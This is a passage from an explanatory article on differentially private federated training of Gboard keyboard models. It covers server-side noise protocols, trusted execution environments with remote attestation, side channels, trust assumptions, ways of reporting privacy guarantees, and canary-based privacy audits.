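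The amount of noise no longer depends on the number of honest clients. If 99 sybils surround Ana, the result is her update plus the full amount of noise, so her guarantee holds. Instead, she has to trust the servers not to collude. If two of the three servers subtract their noise, the remaining standard deviation is 71% of what she was promised and her $\rho$ doubles, even if they do nothing worse.

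A single server could also generate all the noise and send it to the others in encrypted form. That server must never see the noisy result, because it could subtract the noise. Capano and colleagues estimate that this would add about 10% to the running time and give the same accuracy as central DP.

### Noise that nobody knows

The strongest design generates the noise inside a cryptographic protocol, so that no single server learns it. The servers contribute random numbers, combine them in secret-shared form and turn the result into Gaussian noise without revealing it. This design needs no extra noise to allow for collusion, because no server knows any part of the noise that it could subtract.

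In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues knew of no such protocol for model updates and expected the overhead to be impractical. Capano and colleagues have since measured this overhead. The table shows how long servers took to generate noise over a wide-area network.

| Servers | Gaussian noise | Discrete Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Three, of which one may be curious | 18.6 seconds | 233 seconds |
| Three, of which one may be malicious | 18.8 seconds | 262 seconds |
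| Two, of which one may be malicious | 107 seconds | 1,638 seconds |

With three servers, protecting against a malicious one adds almost no overhead for Gaussian noise. Discrete noise takes much longer because the usual methods draw random numbers until one is acceptable. The number of attempts could reveal something about the noise, so the servers have to make a fixed, large number of attempts every time. Skellam noise, the best choice when clients add the noise themselves, took about 20 minutes even on a fast local network.

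For the model with 90,000 parameters, one step of federated training on a local network took 0.25 seconds when clients added the noise and 3.11 seconds when the servers generated Gaussian noise in the protocol. Capano and colleagues call this overhead impractical for federated learning, but their simulated clients respond almost instantly, whereas the 2022 Gboard run averaged more than four minutes per round. If the time grows in proportion to the size of the model, generating noise for 2.4 million parameters would take about 77 seconds on a local network. Servers in different organisations would probably be farther apart, and long-distance communication made the protocols about ten times slower, so the noise would take roughly 13 minutes. The servers could prepare it in advance because it doesn't depend on the updates, but they would still produce it more slowly than Gboard used it.

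An operator that accepts this drawback still has to find independent organisations to run the other servers. Ana cannot see whether those organisations are independent or what programs their servers run.

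## Letting outsiders verify what the server runs

Ana would need to trust the server's operator much less if the hardware kept the operator out of the running program and let her phone check which program it was. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are designed to do both. With a TEE, the operator can use ordinary central DP without being able to see the exact sum or the data behind it.

### What the hardware provides

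A data centre usually runs many virtual machines, or simulated computers, on each physical one. The software that manages them, called the hypervisor, can normally read and change everything in their memory. Anyone who controls the hypervisor can therefore read whatever the phones have sent.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how one of the two TEE technologies in Google's system prevents this. The chip encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and detects attempts to swap in altered or outdated contents. A small separate processor on the chip creates and protects the keys.

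This processor also provides remote attestation. When a virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the software inside and signs a report that contains it. The signing key comes from a secret that AMD builds into the chip, and anyone can check the signature against AMD's certificates. The program can include its own public encryption key in the report. If Ana's phone encrypts something with that key, only the program with that fingerprint can decrypt it.

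The fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program protects privacy. To let outsiders check this, the operator has to publish source code that they can build themselves, so they can confirm it produces the same fingerprint.

### Ana's text now leaves her phone

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a system for Google. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) described a production version that computes statistics. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described the version that trains Gboard's models.

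Phones in this system upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and TEEs do all the training. Federated learning was originally defined by keeping training data on the device, which this system gives up. Since 2024, Google's researchers have defined the term by whether clients control their data and the programs that may use it, wherever those programs run.

The change makes a failure of the protection more harmful. Someone who defeats the new system's encryption gets Ana's full sentences, whereas a stolen update showed only which words she had typed.

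### From upload to released model

Training a model takes six steps:

1. An engineer writes the training program in Python and puts all of it into an access policy, along with the fingerprints of the software that may run it. Google signs the policy and publishes it in a transparency log, a public list whose operator cannot change or delete entries without others being able to detect it.
2. Ana's phone downloads the policy and a public encryption key. The key comes from the key service, a program that runs in its own group of TEEs. The phone checks the key service's attestation, then checks that the log contains both the policy and the key service's software.
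3. The phone encrypts her text, ties it cryptographically to the policy and uploads it to ordinary storage.
4. Once enough phones have uploaded, the operator starts the training program in a TEE called the root. The key service compares the root's attestation with the policy and sends it the decryption keys only if they match.
5. The root decides which uploads to use in each round and divides the work among other TEEs, after checking their attestation too. The program clips each contribution, adds up the results and adds the noise.
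6. The root releases the noisy models. Any other data that depends on the uploads leaves the TEEs only in encrypted form.

The sample policy that Daly and colleagues publish sets a maximum $\rho$ of 0.58, and the program stops with an error if training would exceed it. Because a policy lists every program that may ever use an upload, a reader can also add up the privacy loss that those programs allow. That total covers only one upload, and Ana's next upload may come with a different policy.

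Her phone checks only the key service, which then checks all the other programs for it. This lets the phone upload and disconnect days before training starts.

The log stops Google from secretly treating Ana differently. Without it, Google could send her phone a special policy that allowed a program to release her text, and every other check would still pass. Phones accept only logged policies, so anyone who watches the log can see every policy a phone could accept. An independent non-profit organisation runs the log.

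This design also withstands the fake participants that undermine secure aggregation. The program adds all the noise itself, so Ana keeps her full guarantee even if every other upload in the round is fake. Eichner and colleagues also considered an operator who submits many copies of Ana's upload as different people's data. Her text would affect the sum far more than the clip norm allows. To prevent this, the key service tracks which uploads a program has already used.

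Google can still keep parts of the process secret, such as a proprietary model design. The guarantee holds for any data that each person might contribute, so it also holds if a secret function first transforms each person's data, as long as the function processes each person separately and keeps no data from one person to the next. The published program has to enforce this, because otherwise the function could copy Ana's text into a thousand other people's results before clipping.

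### Restarting without releasing a round twice

Training can take weeks, and machines fail. An operator could also crash the program on purpose to get several noisy versions of the same round and average them. The system therefore has to resume training without releasing any round's result twice.

Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that runs for 1,000 rounds. It saves its progress in encrypted form after every round and releases a noisy model after every tenth. If it crashes during round 206, it can resume from the progress saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It can't go back to round 199, because it would then release the model for round 200 again.

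The key service enforces this rule. The root can release a model only if the key service records, in the same step, which saved progress belongs to that model. After a crash, a new root fetches the latest record from the key service and rejects any older saved progress. An operator who crashes the program several times between rounds 200 and 210 therefore gets no extra models to average.

The operator might instead try to erase the record, but the key service keeps its records and the decryption keys together in the memory of several TEEs. Restarting all the TEEs to clear the records would also destroy the keys, so nobody could decrypt the uploads again.

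The system is less strict about how long it keeps data. The key service deletes each key after a fixed time, but TEEs have no clock of their own and get the time from the operator. Phones won't upload if the key service's clock is far from the real time, but an operator could slow the clock after the upload to delay the keys' deletion. Cheu and colleagues therefore call the time limit a best-effort measure that outsiders can't verify.

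### Results for Gboard

The new system can learn from more people than the old one. To train a Japanese model with the old system, Google ran 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones over 38 days. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one.

The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, and training used all of them. Preparing an upload takes much less work than training, so phones rarely failed to finish. The old system's 38 days included training, but the new system trained after the six days of collection, so the two periods are not directly comparable. The numbers of phones are a more meaningful comparison. Each run needed 19.5 million contributions, or about 2.3 for each phone in the old system and 1.1 for each upload in the new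 one.

The root can also space out each person's contributions as evenly as possible, because it has all the uploads before training starts. In the old system, the spacing depended on when people charged their phones. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on an English model with 6,500 contributions per round:

| After 5,000 rounds | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum participations | 8 | 3 |
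| Minimum separation | 561 rounds | 1,822 rounds |
| Noise multiplier needed for $\rho = 0.232$ | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| $\rho$ with a noise multiplier of 5.16 | 0.79 | 0.232 |

The 0.79 follows from the row above, because $\rho$ is inversely proportional to the square of the noise multiplier. The new system therefore needs 46% less noise for the same guarantee. The real gain is somewhat larger, because the root can also use the exact spacing to select a better pattern of correlated noise.

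The spacing also shows how long to train. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 per round, the root uses every upload once in about 1,822 rounds. It can continue through round 5,466 without using any upload a fourth time, but one more round would cause a jump in the noise required throughout the run. Daly and colleagues recommend stopping just before such a jump.

They also tested English models on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Calculated for the same kind of noise, $\rho$ was 0.215 for the best model from the new system and 0.641 for the model then in use. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, the conversion formula used earlier gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the older one. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected were about the same. Training took three weeks, compared with two months for the older model.

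The test shows that Google could strengthen the guarantee considerably without making the keyboard worse. It is weaker evidence that the new system makes the keyboard better, since the main typing measures did not improve.

### Current limits

The largest model that Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters. It is larger than the Gboard models described earlier but tiny compared with today's large language models. The English run used only 14 machines. Much larger models would probably need graphics processors with similar protection, and faster communication between the TEEs.

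Training also has to finish before the keys expire. If keys last 30 days and collection takes six days, 24 days remain for training. Waiting for more uploads improves privacy but leaves less time to train.

The operator can't read the uploads but can see which ones the root fetches for each round, so the guarantee can't include the extra privacy that comes from keeping the random choice of participants secret. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads in a way that outsiders can verify, or having the root fetch more uploads than it needs and secretly use only some of them. Either method would lower $\rho$ without adding noise.

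### What leaks from a protected server

Encryption hides the data a program processes, but not everything about how the program runs. A side channel is any visible effect of a computation, such as its duration or memory use, that depends on secret data. Side channels can defeat DP because they leak information before the program adds noise.

In March 2026, Bell-Clark and colleagues described two side channels in Google's analytics system, which uses the same key service and basic design as the training system. The analytics system counts the people in each group, such as those who use a certain app on a certain kind of phone. Several TEEs each count part of the data and send encrypted partial counts to a root, which adds them up and applies the noise.

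The first leak is the length of those messages, which grows when one person's data adds a new group, as in the earlier Reddit example.

The second is memory use. The program stores its counts in a table that grows in large, predictable steps whenever it fills up. If the table is nearly full, one person's data can trigger the next step by adding a new group. The machine's operator can see this growth with ordinary monitoring tools, without interfering with the TEE.

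To hide the length, Bell-Clark and colleagues add a random amount of padding to each message. They calculate the most that one person could change the length, $\Delta$, and add

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \Delta + \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta} + \eta\right)$$

bytes, where $\eta$ is random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$. Padding can't be negative, so the formula shifts the noise upwards until it would very rarely fall below zero. If $\Delta$ is 27 bytes, as in the Reddit example, then $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$ require about 257 bytes on average. That is little for a long message, and each time the number of groups doubles, the relative overhead halves. The padded length is a noisy release in its own right, so anyone calculating the total guarantee has to include its $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ too.

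For memory, the paper proposes enlarging the table at random moments. After each new entry, the program would compare a noisy count of the groups with a noisy limit, and enlarge the table if the count was higher. A fixed rule would still enlarge the table before it overflowed. Google has built the padding into its open-source library, but the paper presents the randomised table only as a proposal.

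Four other side channels remain open:

- **When the TEEs send messages to each other.** The timing can depend on how long the data took to process.
- **Which parts of memory the program reads and writes.** This can depend on the values it is handling.
- **Which instructions it runs.** A program may take different branches for different data.
- **When a piece of memory changes.** SEV-SNP encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way every time, so an observer can tell whether the value has changed without knowing what it is. Newer chips can hide the encrypted memory from the hypervisor as well.

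A technique called oblivious RAM hides which parts of memory a program uses, but it takes more time and memory. Eichner and colleagues point out that side channels could also leak the noise, which must stay as secret inside a TEE as on an ordinary server.

Bell-Clark and colleagues studied only statistical queries, so their measurements don't show how much the training system leaks. Some of its risks will be different. A model update has a fixed length, but Ana's uploaded text does not, so the size of her upload may show roughly how much she typed unless her phone pads it. Longer text may also take longer to process, so processing time could reveal its length too.

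### Whom Ana still has to trust

With ordinary central DP, a single dishonest administrator can expose Ana's data. Eichner and colleagues argue that under their design, exposing it requires two failures, one in the TEE and one among the people who run the system. This is an improvement, but Ana must still trust several parties.

| Whom she trusts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The chip maker | A flaw or a stolen key lets someone read protected memory or forge an attestation |
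| Whoever houses the servers | Someone tampers physically with the machines |
| The authors of the keyboard app and the phone's operating system | The software skips the checks or sends her text somewhere else |
| The log's operator | It confirms that a policy is in the log when the public can't see it |
| People who read the published code | Nobody notices that a program protects too little |

Shen and Qin (2026) showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that attackers with full control of a server's software could forge attestation reports on the first generation of SEV-SNP chips. With a forged report, an unprotected program could pass as an approved one and receive the decryption keys. Checking the reported firmware version doesn't help, because the attacker can forge that too. A cautious verifier would therefore have to reject that generation of chips.

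Chip makers give physical attacks less attention. In October 2025, researchers exposed protected data by attaching a device to a server's memory connection. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack could extract private signing keys, but there was no evidence of its use outside the laboratory. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope.

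This exclusion matters a great deal when the operator owns the data centre. Asad and colleagues explain that, under the security model, users don't have to trust a cloud company as the operator of the hypervisor, but they do have to trust it not to tamper with the hardware. A TEE can therefore protect Ana from an intruder or an administrator who works remotely, but not from a company determined to attack its own machines. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip maker and the operator don't collude.

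Ana must also trust the app on her phone, which handles her text before encryption. A dishonest version could send a copy elsewhere. Google publishes the code that checks the attestation and encrypts the upload, but Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that the apps containing this code may be proprietary or may not allow outsiders to rebuild an identical copy. Ana therefore can't easily confirm that her app matches the published code. She also relies on the phone to limit how often it uploads. In the analytics system, the guarantee covers one upload, so daily uploads give her a weaker guarantee than monthly ones.

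### Somebody has to read the code

Ana's phone can check that Google has published a policy, but someone has to read the program in that policy to check that it adds enough noise.

One of the sample programs that Daly and colleagues publish releases a running total with a random whole number between −10 and 10 added to it. Suppose Ana's data raises the total by 1. Then there is a 1 in 21 chance of a result that would be impossible without her data, so $\delta$ is at least 1/21, or about 0.048, which is far too high for a real guarantee. The program also places no limit on how much one person can add. It is only meant to demonstrate the system's functions, but if Google signed and logged a policy containing it, the TEEs would run it exactly as written.

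This check is fairly simple in the analytics system because the policy specifies an approved DP algorithm and its $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The training system is more flexible because it accepts any Python program, but this gives the reader more to check. Daly and colleagues warned in 2024 that policies would have to stay simple enough to convince outside researchers.

A phone may upload as soon as a policy is in the log, before anyone outside Google has read it. An auditor who later finds a mistake can expose it but can't undo the release. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could require a second signature from an independent auditor before accepting a policy, so that the auditor could catch mistakes before phones upload under it. They added this idea to their paper in 2025 and noted that Google's production system did not yet use it.

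### Other designs with protected hardware

Meta's Papaya system uses a TEE without collecting people's text. Phones train on their own data and send only updates, which the TEE combines. If the TEE failed, it would expose the updates and not the text. But phones still have to do the training, which limits the size of the model, and Eichner and colleagues say that Papaya doesn't let outsiders verify what the server runs.

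*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes a design that also leaves the text on the phone but uses the phones as auditors. It is for training with correlated noise, where the server has to keep a record of earlier noise and of who has taken part. If the TEE saves this history to disk, the operator can later load an old copy and repeat a round. If the TEE keeps the history only in memory, a crash erases it.

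In this design, the TEE picks random clients in each round and asks them to confirm the history it has loaded. A client signs a given version only once, so an operator who wants to start a second copy from the same point needs a fresh set of signatures. The operator can't choose the clients, so it is very unlikely to get enough fake ones. The group is large enough that the chance of failure is about one in 100 million over 10,000 rounds.

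The measured data overhead for each phone is small. An auditor receives about 5 kilobytes and sends back 64 bytes. A phone that contributes an update receives another 5 kilobytes and sends 144 extra bytes, compared with 5.2 megabytes for an uncompressed update to the 1.3-million-parameter keyboard model. But the number of auditors needed rises quickly if many clients are fake or drop out, or if few are available when the TEE chooses auditors.

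The part of the program that protects the history is about 700 lines long, excluding libraries. Two earlier systems for the same purpose needed about 1,100 and 2,300 lines. The shorter program is easier to check, and its designers used software to formally verify the main protocol. The design also needs only one server with a TEE and can recover from a crash, whereas Google's key service relies on a group of TEEs and loses the uploads if the whole group fails. Google's design, however, has been used extensively in production.

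### Proving the noise with cryptography

With cryptography, outsiders can check the noise without trusting a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. A server could use one to show that the model it released equals the true sum plus properly generated noise.

The server first publishes a commitment to the sum, which hides the sum's value but prevents the server from changing it later. The server must also prove that the sum contains the clipped updates the phones sent.

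The noise is harder to verify, because any single value could have come from an honest random draw. If the server chose the noise itself, it could pick zero and claim to have drawn it at random. So the server commits to a list of secret random bits, and other parties then publish random bits of their own. The server combines the two lists by flipping each secret bit whose matching public bit is 1. It can't control the result, because it committed to its bits before seeing the public ones. Outsiders can't work out the result because they don't know the secret bits. The server turns the combined bits into noise and proves that it did so correctly.

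The simplest way to make noise from bits is to count the ones. With $N$ fair bits, the count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt N/2$, so noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ requires $N = 4\sigma^2$ bits. A published count of people with $\sigma = 10$ needs 400 bits. For a keyboard model with a clip norm of 5, a noise multiplier of 7 and updates multiplied by 1,000 before rounding, $\sigma$ is 35,000, so each parameter needs 4.9 billion bits in every round. Other methods use far fewer bits, but the server then has to prove that it did a more complicated calculation correctly for each of the model's millions of parameters. Such proofs are much better suited to publishing a few statistics than to training a model.

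Even a perfect proof shows Ana only that the server added the noise. The operator can still read her update and knows exactly what noise the server added. To keep her update secret as well, the operator would have to combine the proof with something like the multi-server protocols described earlier. A TEE can let her verify the noise and keep her update secret with much less computation, as long as the hardware is secure and the published program is sound.

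## Testing the guarantee and stating it correctly

Few phone owners will ever check an attestation or a cryptographic proof. Most will only see a phrase such as "trained with differential privacy", which could describe a system with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 or a million. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know exactly what the operator guarantees, how much that limits a real attacker, and whether anyone has tested the software.

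### What a complete claim contains

In their 2023 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues list the details an operator should publish along with $\varepsilon$. Xu and colleagues addressed each item on the list for the Gboard models.

| Item | Gboard's answer | What it means for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| DP setting | Central; the provider is "trusted to correctly implement the mechanism" | The guarantee puts no limit on what Google's servers can see |
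| Data uses covered | One training run, for "well-behaved clients"; not tuning or the choice of the final model | Other uses of her text need guarantees of their own |
| Output | The whole sequence of noisy updates | She has protection from people who receive intermediate models |
| Privacy unit | One device | A second device weakens her guarantee |
| Neighbouring datasets | Zero-out | The stated $\varepsilon$ is about whether she took part; for what she typed, it is higher |
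| Type of accounting | zCDP, plus a numerical method for $\varepsilon$ | Experts can repeat the calculation |
| Accounting assumptions | A maximum number of participations and a minimum separation, which a timer on the phone enforces | She relies on her phone's software, but not on random sampling |
| Formal statement | $\rho$ between 0.2 and 2; $\varepsilon$ from 4.49 to 13.69 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ | Her protection depends on her language |
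| Verifiability | Open-source code for the core algorithm and key parts of the system | She can check the method, but not what Google's servers ran |

The phrase "well-behaved clients" is easy to misread. Xu and colleagues use it to mean clients that follow the algorithm faithfully, including the limits on participation. If a bug in the timer lets Ana's phone join every night, her phone is no longer well-behaved and the stated guarantee doesn't apply to her, even though she has done nothing wrong.

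Gboard's models were also pretrained on public web pages, which the guarantee does not cover. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that public datasets can contain private information. If someone had posted Ana's address on a forum, the model could have learned it from that post.

An operator could answer every item and still not tell Ana the total privacy loss over all the models her phone has helped to train. The answers could also leave out who can read her update before the server adds the noise, and for how long. Both matter to her.

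### The same questions for Apple

Apple has collected various data from iPhones and Macs under local DP, with an $\varepsilon$ between 2 and 16 according to Ponomareva and colleagues. Gboard's range is similar, but the guarantees differ. Apple's holds against Apple itself because each device adds its own noise, whereas Google's does not hold against Google. But Apple's $\varepsilon$ covers only one day of a person's data, while Google's covers a device for a whole training run. At 16 a day, simple addition gives a total of 480 after 30 days.

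*A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) reports that Apple treated one person's data from different days as independent, and calls this severely flawed. It also gives a different range for Apple's $\varepsilon$, from 6 to 43. Cyffers says that Apple advertised a budget of 1 while allowing 16 per day. Reconciling these figures requires knowing which data and what period each one covers.

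Facebook's movement statistics have the same problem of daily totals. Microsoft's stated $\varepsilon$ of 4 instead covers everything a user contributes in six months, but Ponomareva and colleagues note that the company gave no details of any product that used it.

### From epsilon to an attacker's chances

Suppose an attacker studies the released models and accuses Ana of taking part if the evidence looks strong enough. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance of accusing her if she did not take part, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance of accusing her if she did. The attacker's accusations are credible only if the FPR is low, such as 0.1%.

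The definition of DP requires

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta .$$

Gboard's German re-ranking model has an $\varepsilon$ of 9.01, so $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 8,200. At an FPR of 0.1%, the formula limits the TPR to 820%, which has no effect because a TPR can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition with the two datasets swapped lowers the limit only to 99.99%.

The true limit is far lower, because the noise is Gaussian. Everything Ana's phone contributes during the run can shift the released results by at most $\mu$ standard deviations of the noise, where

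$$\mu = \sqrt{2\rho} = \sqrt{2 \times 0.89} \approx 1.33 .$$

The attacker can therefore do no better than someone who sees a single random number and has to decide whether it came from a Gaussian centred on 0 or one centred on 1.33, each with a standard deviation of 1. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the best possible result is

$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \mu\right).$$

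To keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, the attacker can accuse Ana only if the number is above 3.09. If she took part, that threshold is 1.76 standard deviations above the number's average, so the number exceeds it about 4% of the time. An attacker with this false positive rate would miss at least 96% of participants.

The table gives the highest possible TPR for three of the 2023 models.

| Model | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ | $\mu$ | FPR 0.1% | FPR 1% | FPR 10% |
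|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US English, next word | 0.25 | 4.49 | 0.71 | 0.9% | 5% | 28% |
| German, re-ranking | 0.89 | 9.01 | 1.33 | 4% | 16% | 52% |
| Portuguese (Portugal), next word | 1.86 | 13.69 | 1.93 | 12% | 35% | 74% |

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same curve also limits attempts to recover data. In such an attack, the FPR stands for the attacker's chance of success without the model. An attacker with a 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) chance of guessing Ana's four-digit PIN could raise that chance to at most 0.85% by studying the German model.

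These limits depend on the other items in the privacy statement. If the attacker knows that Ana took part and wants to know which of two messages she typed, $\mu$ doubles to 2.67 and the limit at an FPR of 0.1% rises from 4% to 34%. If a phone helped train all five Spanish models counted earlier, as often as the rules allowed, the total $\rho$ is 2.77 and the limit at the same FPR is 23%.

### Publishing the whole curve

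Gomez and colleagues want operators to publish $\mu$ as the main measure of privacy, because a single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can make a system look much less private than it is. Their example is an image classifier with $\varepsilon = 8$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. At an FPR of 10%, the full calculation gives an upper bound of 61% on the TPR, while the pair alone gives 99.95%.

Values of $\varepsilon$ are also not comparable unless $\delta$ is the same. The same German model has an $\varepsilon$ of 9.01 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ and about 6.1 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. (A $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ would be too large for millions of phones, but it is common in papers that use small datasets.) With Gaussian noise, an $\varepsilon$ of 8 at $\delta = 10^{-9}$ is a stronger guarantee than an $\varepsilon$ of 6 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

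If the server adds Gaussian noise and doesn't rely on random sampling for privacy, a Gaussian curve describes the guarantee exactly. With sampling, the curve is approximately Gaussian, so Gomez and colleagues use software to find the smallest $\mu$ that never understates the risk. They found a very close fit for training with a noise multiplier of at least 2 and at least 400 steps, provided the sampling is actually random.

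Some mechanisms have no finite $\mu$. One is the procedure from the first section that publishes the full text of one randomly chosen participant. It gives each participant a small chance of complete exposure, which is worse than the privacy loss under Gaussian noise, however little noise is added.

Cyffers prefers to calculate with measures like $\mu$ and then convert the result to $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so that everyone reports in the same format. In this view, a slightly loose conversion does little harm because only the order of magnitude of $\varepsilon$ matters. For Gboard there is no need to choose, since Xu and colleagues published $\rho$ and anyone can calculate the curve from it. Operators that use Gaussian noise can easily do the same.

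### Do large epsilons mean anything?

Ponomareva and colleagues say that if $\varepsilon$ is above the usual limit of 10, the guarantee alone is not enough evidence that a model protects its training data, and an operator may also need to test the model.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues think that even values of $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 10 are unsafe. They compare DP with randomised response, a survey method in which people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with a fixed probability and otherwise give the opposite answer. With $\varepsilon = 8$, people would tell the truth 99.97% of the time, so their answers would have no real protection. They also cite a press report in which one of DP's inventors called values as high as 14 pointless.

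The comparison is correct for randomised response but misleading for Gaussian noise. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana took part in training the German model. With $\mu = 1.33$, the attacker's best guess is right at most $\Phi(\mu/2)$, or 75%, of the time. With randomised response at an $\varepsilon$ of 9.01, it would be right 99.99% of the time. Lowering that to 75% requires an $\varepsilon$ of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, the level of the original two-coin version from 1965. Gaussian noise is worse than the two-coin version in one respect, because it occasionally produces much stronger evidence. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is at most 0.3% for the two-coin version and 4% for the German model.

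Cyffers adds that the number of possible secrets matters. Suppose an app asks for someone's favourite emoji out of 3,790 and uses randomised response. With $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, it would report the wrong emoji 99.92% of the time. Reporting the right one 75% of the time would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 9.3. The same $\varepsilon$ that reveals a yes-or-no answer therefore leaves considerable doubt about a choice from thousands.

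Experiments with very large values of $\varepsilon$ also support this. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a language model for which an $\varepsilon$ of 320 per example made an attack that extracts training text 15 times less successful. But it is much easier to decide whether one known record was in the data, and the strongest attacks of that kind come close to the theoretical limit.

The sceptics are therefore right that an $\varepsilon$ of 8 or 9, with no further details, rules out very little. Gboard's models are safer than their $\varepsilon$ alone shows, because the published $\rho$ and the Gaussian noise rule out much more. A model with a noise multiplier of 0.23 and one participation per client is weakly protected even when these details are taken into account. Its $\mu$ is 4.3, so a well-informed attacker could tell with 98% accuracy whether a given client took part.

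Blanco-Justicia and colleagues conclude that most private machine learning adds noise without a meaningful guarantee, so its privacy has to be measured afterwards. They found that ordinary methods for preventing overfitting (learning the training data too closely) could balance accuracy, privacy and computing time better than DP. Their result is useful evidence about the attacks they tried, but only DP limits attacks that nobody has invented yet.

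### How an audit works

A privacy audit measures how much a training program leaks. The auditor creates an artificial record or client, called a canary, and trains the model many times, including the canary in about half of the runs. The auditor then uses an attack to guess from each result whether the canary was present.

The definition of DP turns the attack's success into a minimum value for $\varepsilon$. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of user-level privacy, gives the formula

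$$\varepsilon_{\text{lower}} = \ln\frac{\text{TPR}_L - \delta}{\text{FPR}_U},$$

where $\text{TPR}_L$ is a cautious low estimate of the true-positive rate and $\text{FPR}_U$ a cautious high estimate of the false-positive rate. A mirrored formula uses the rates of correct and incorrect "absent" answers, and the auditor takes the higher result.

Suppose an attack reports a canary in 200 of the 500 runs that had one and in 5 of the 500 that did not. The raw rates, 40% and 1%, would give an $\varepsilon$ of 3.7. With 95% confidence, the first true rate is at least 35.7% and the second is at most 2.3%, which gives a lower bound of 2.7 on $\varepsilon$. That would be strong evidence of a mistake if the operator had claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 2. It would be consistent with a claim of 8 but would not confirm it.

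Even with a perfect attack, an auditor could not prove an $\varepsilon$ above about 4.9 from 1,000 runs, because 500 runs without a false alarm are too few to show that false alarms are extremely rare. To prove 9.01, the auditor would need about 30,000 runs without the canary and 30,000 with it. Google's old system took 38 days to train one Japanese model, so even 1,000 runs in a row would take more than a century.

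### Auditing a federated model in one run

Auditors can avoid all this retraining by putting many canaries into a single run. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, designed such an audit for federated training:

1. Each canary client picks a random direction in the space of the model's parameters.
2. Whenever it takes part, it sends an update in that direction, as long as the clip norm allows.
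3. After training, the auditor measures the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final model. A value near zero means that the canary left no trace.
4. The auditor compares these cosines with those expected for directions that nobody used.

With millions of parameters, random directions are almost exactly perpendicular to each other and to the real updates, so the canaries barely interfere with training. The cosines for unused directions follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The auditor fits another Gaussian to the canaries' cosines and calculates $\varepsilon$ from how distinguishable the two Gaussians are.

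Andrew and colleagues added 1,000 canaries to 341,000 real clients and trained a next-word model with 4.1 million parameters on Stack Overflow posts. Training ran for 2,048 rounds, and each client took part in one. The canaries lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

| Noise multiplier | Calculated $\varepsilon$ | Estimate from every round's update | Estimate from the final model only |
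|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

The final model revealed far less than the full sequence of updates. For a keyboard model, the column covering every round is more relevant because participating phones receive the intermediate models.

Andrew and colleagues stress that these estimates are not formal bounds. The estimate of 382 even exceeds the proven maximum of 300. In the last row, the audit's 2.69 is much lower than the calculated 30, partly because the calculation assumes an attacker who knows which round a client took part in. The audit's attack searches all 2,048 rounds for the strongest signal. Someone who watches the network may already know the round, so an operator shouldn't quote 2.69 as the model's $\varepsilon$.

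The estimates rose sharply when canaries participated two, four or eight times, so the audit can show how much a limit on participation helps. It makes no assumption about when clients participate, but the canaries have to join in the same way as real clients. Andrew and colleagues suggest choosing a few real phones and replacing their updates with canaries. If the timer on those phones failed and they joined too often, the audit would detect the extra leakage.

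### Better audits and the bugs they find

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed a general method for auditing in one training run in 2023. The auditor adds a random half of the canaries to the training data and then guesses which ones were included, skipping uncertain cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes the resulting bounds as loose, and a loose bound can miss serious mistakes.

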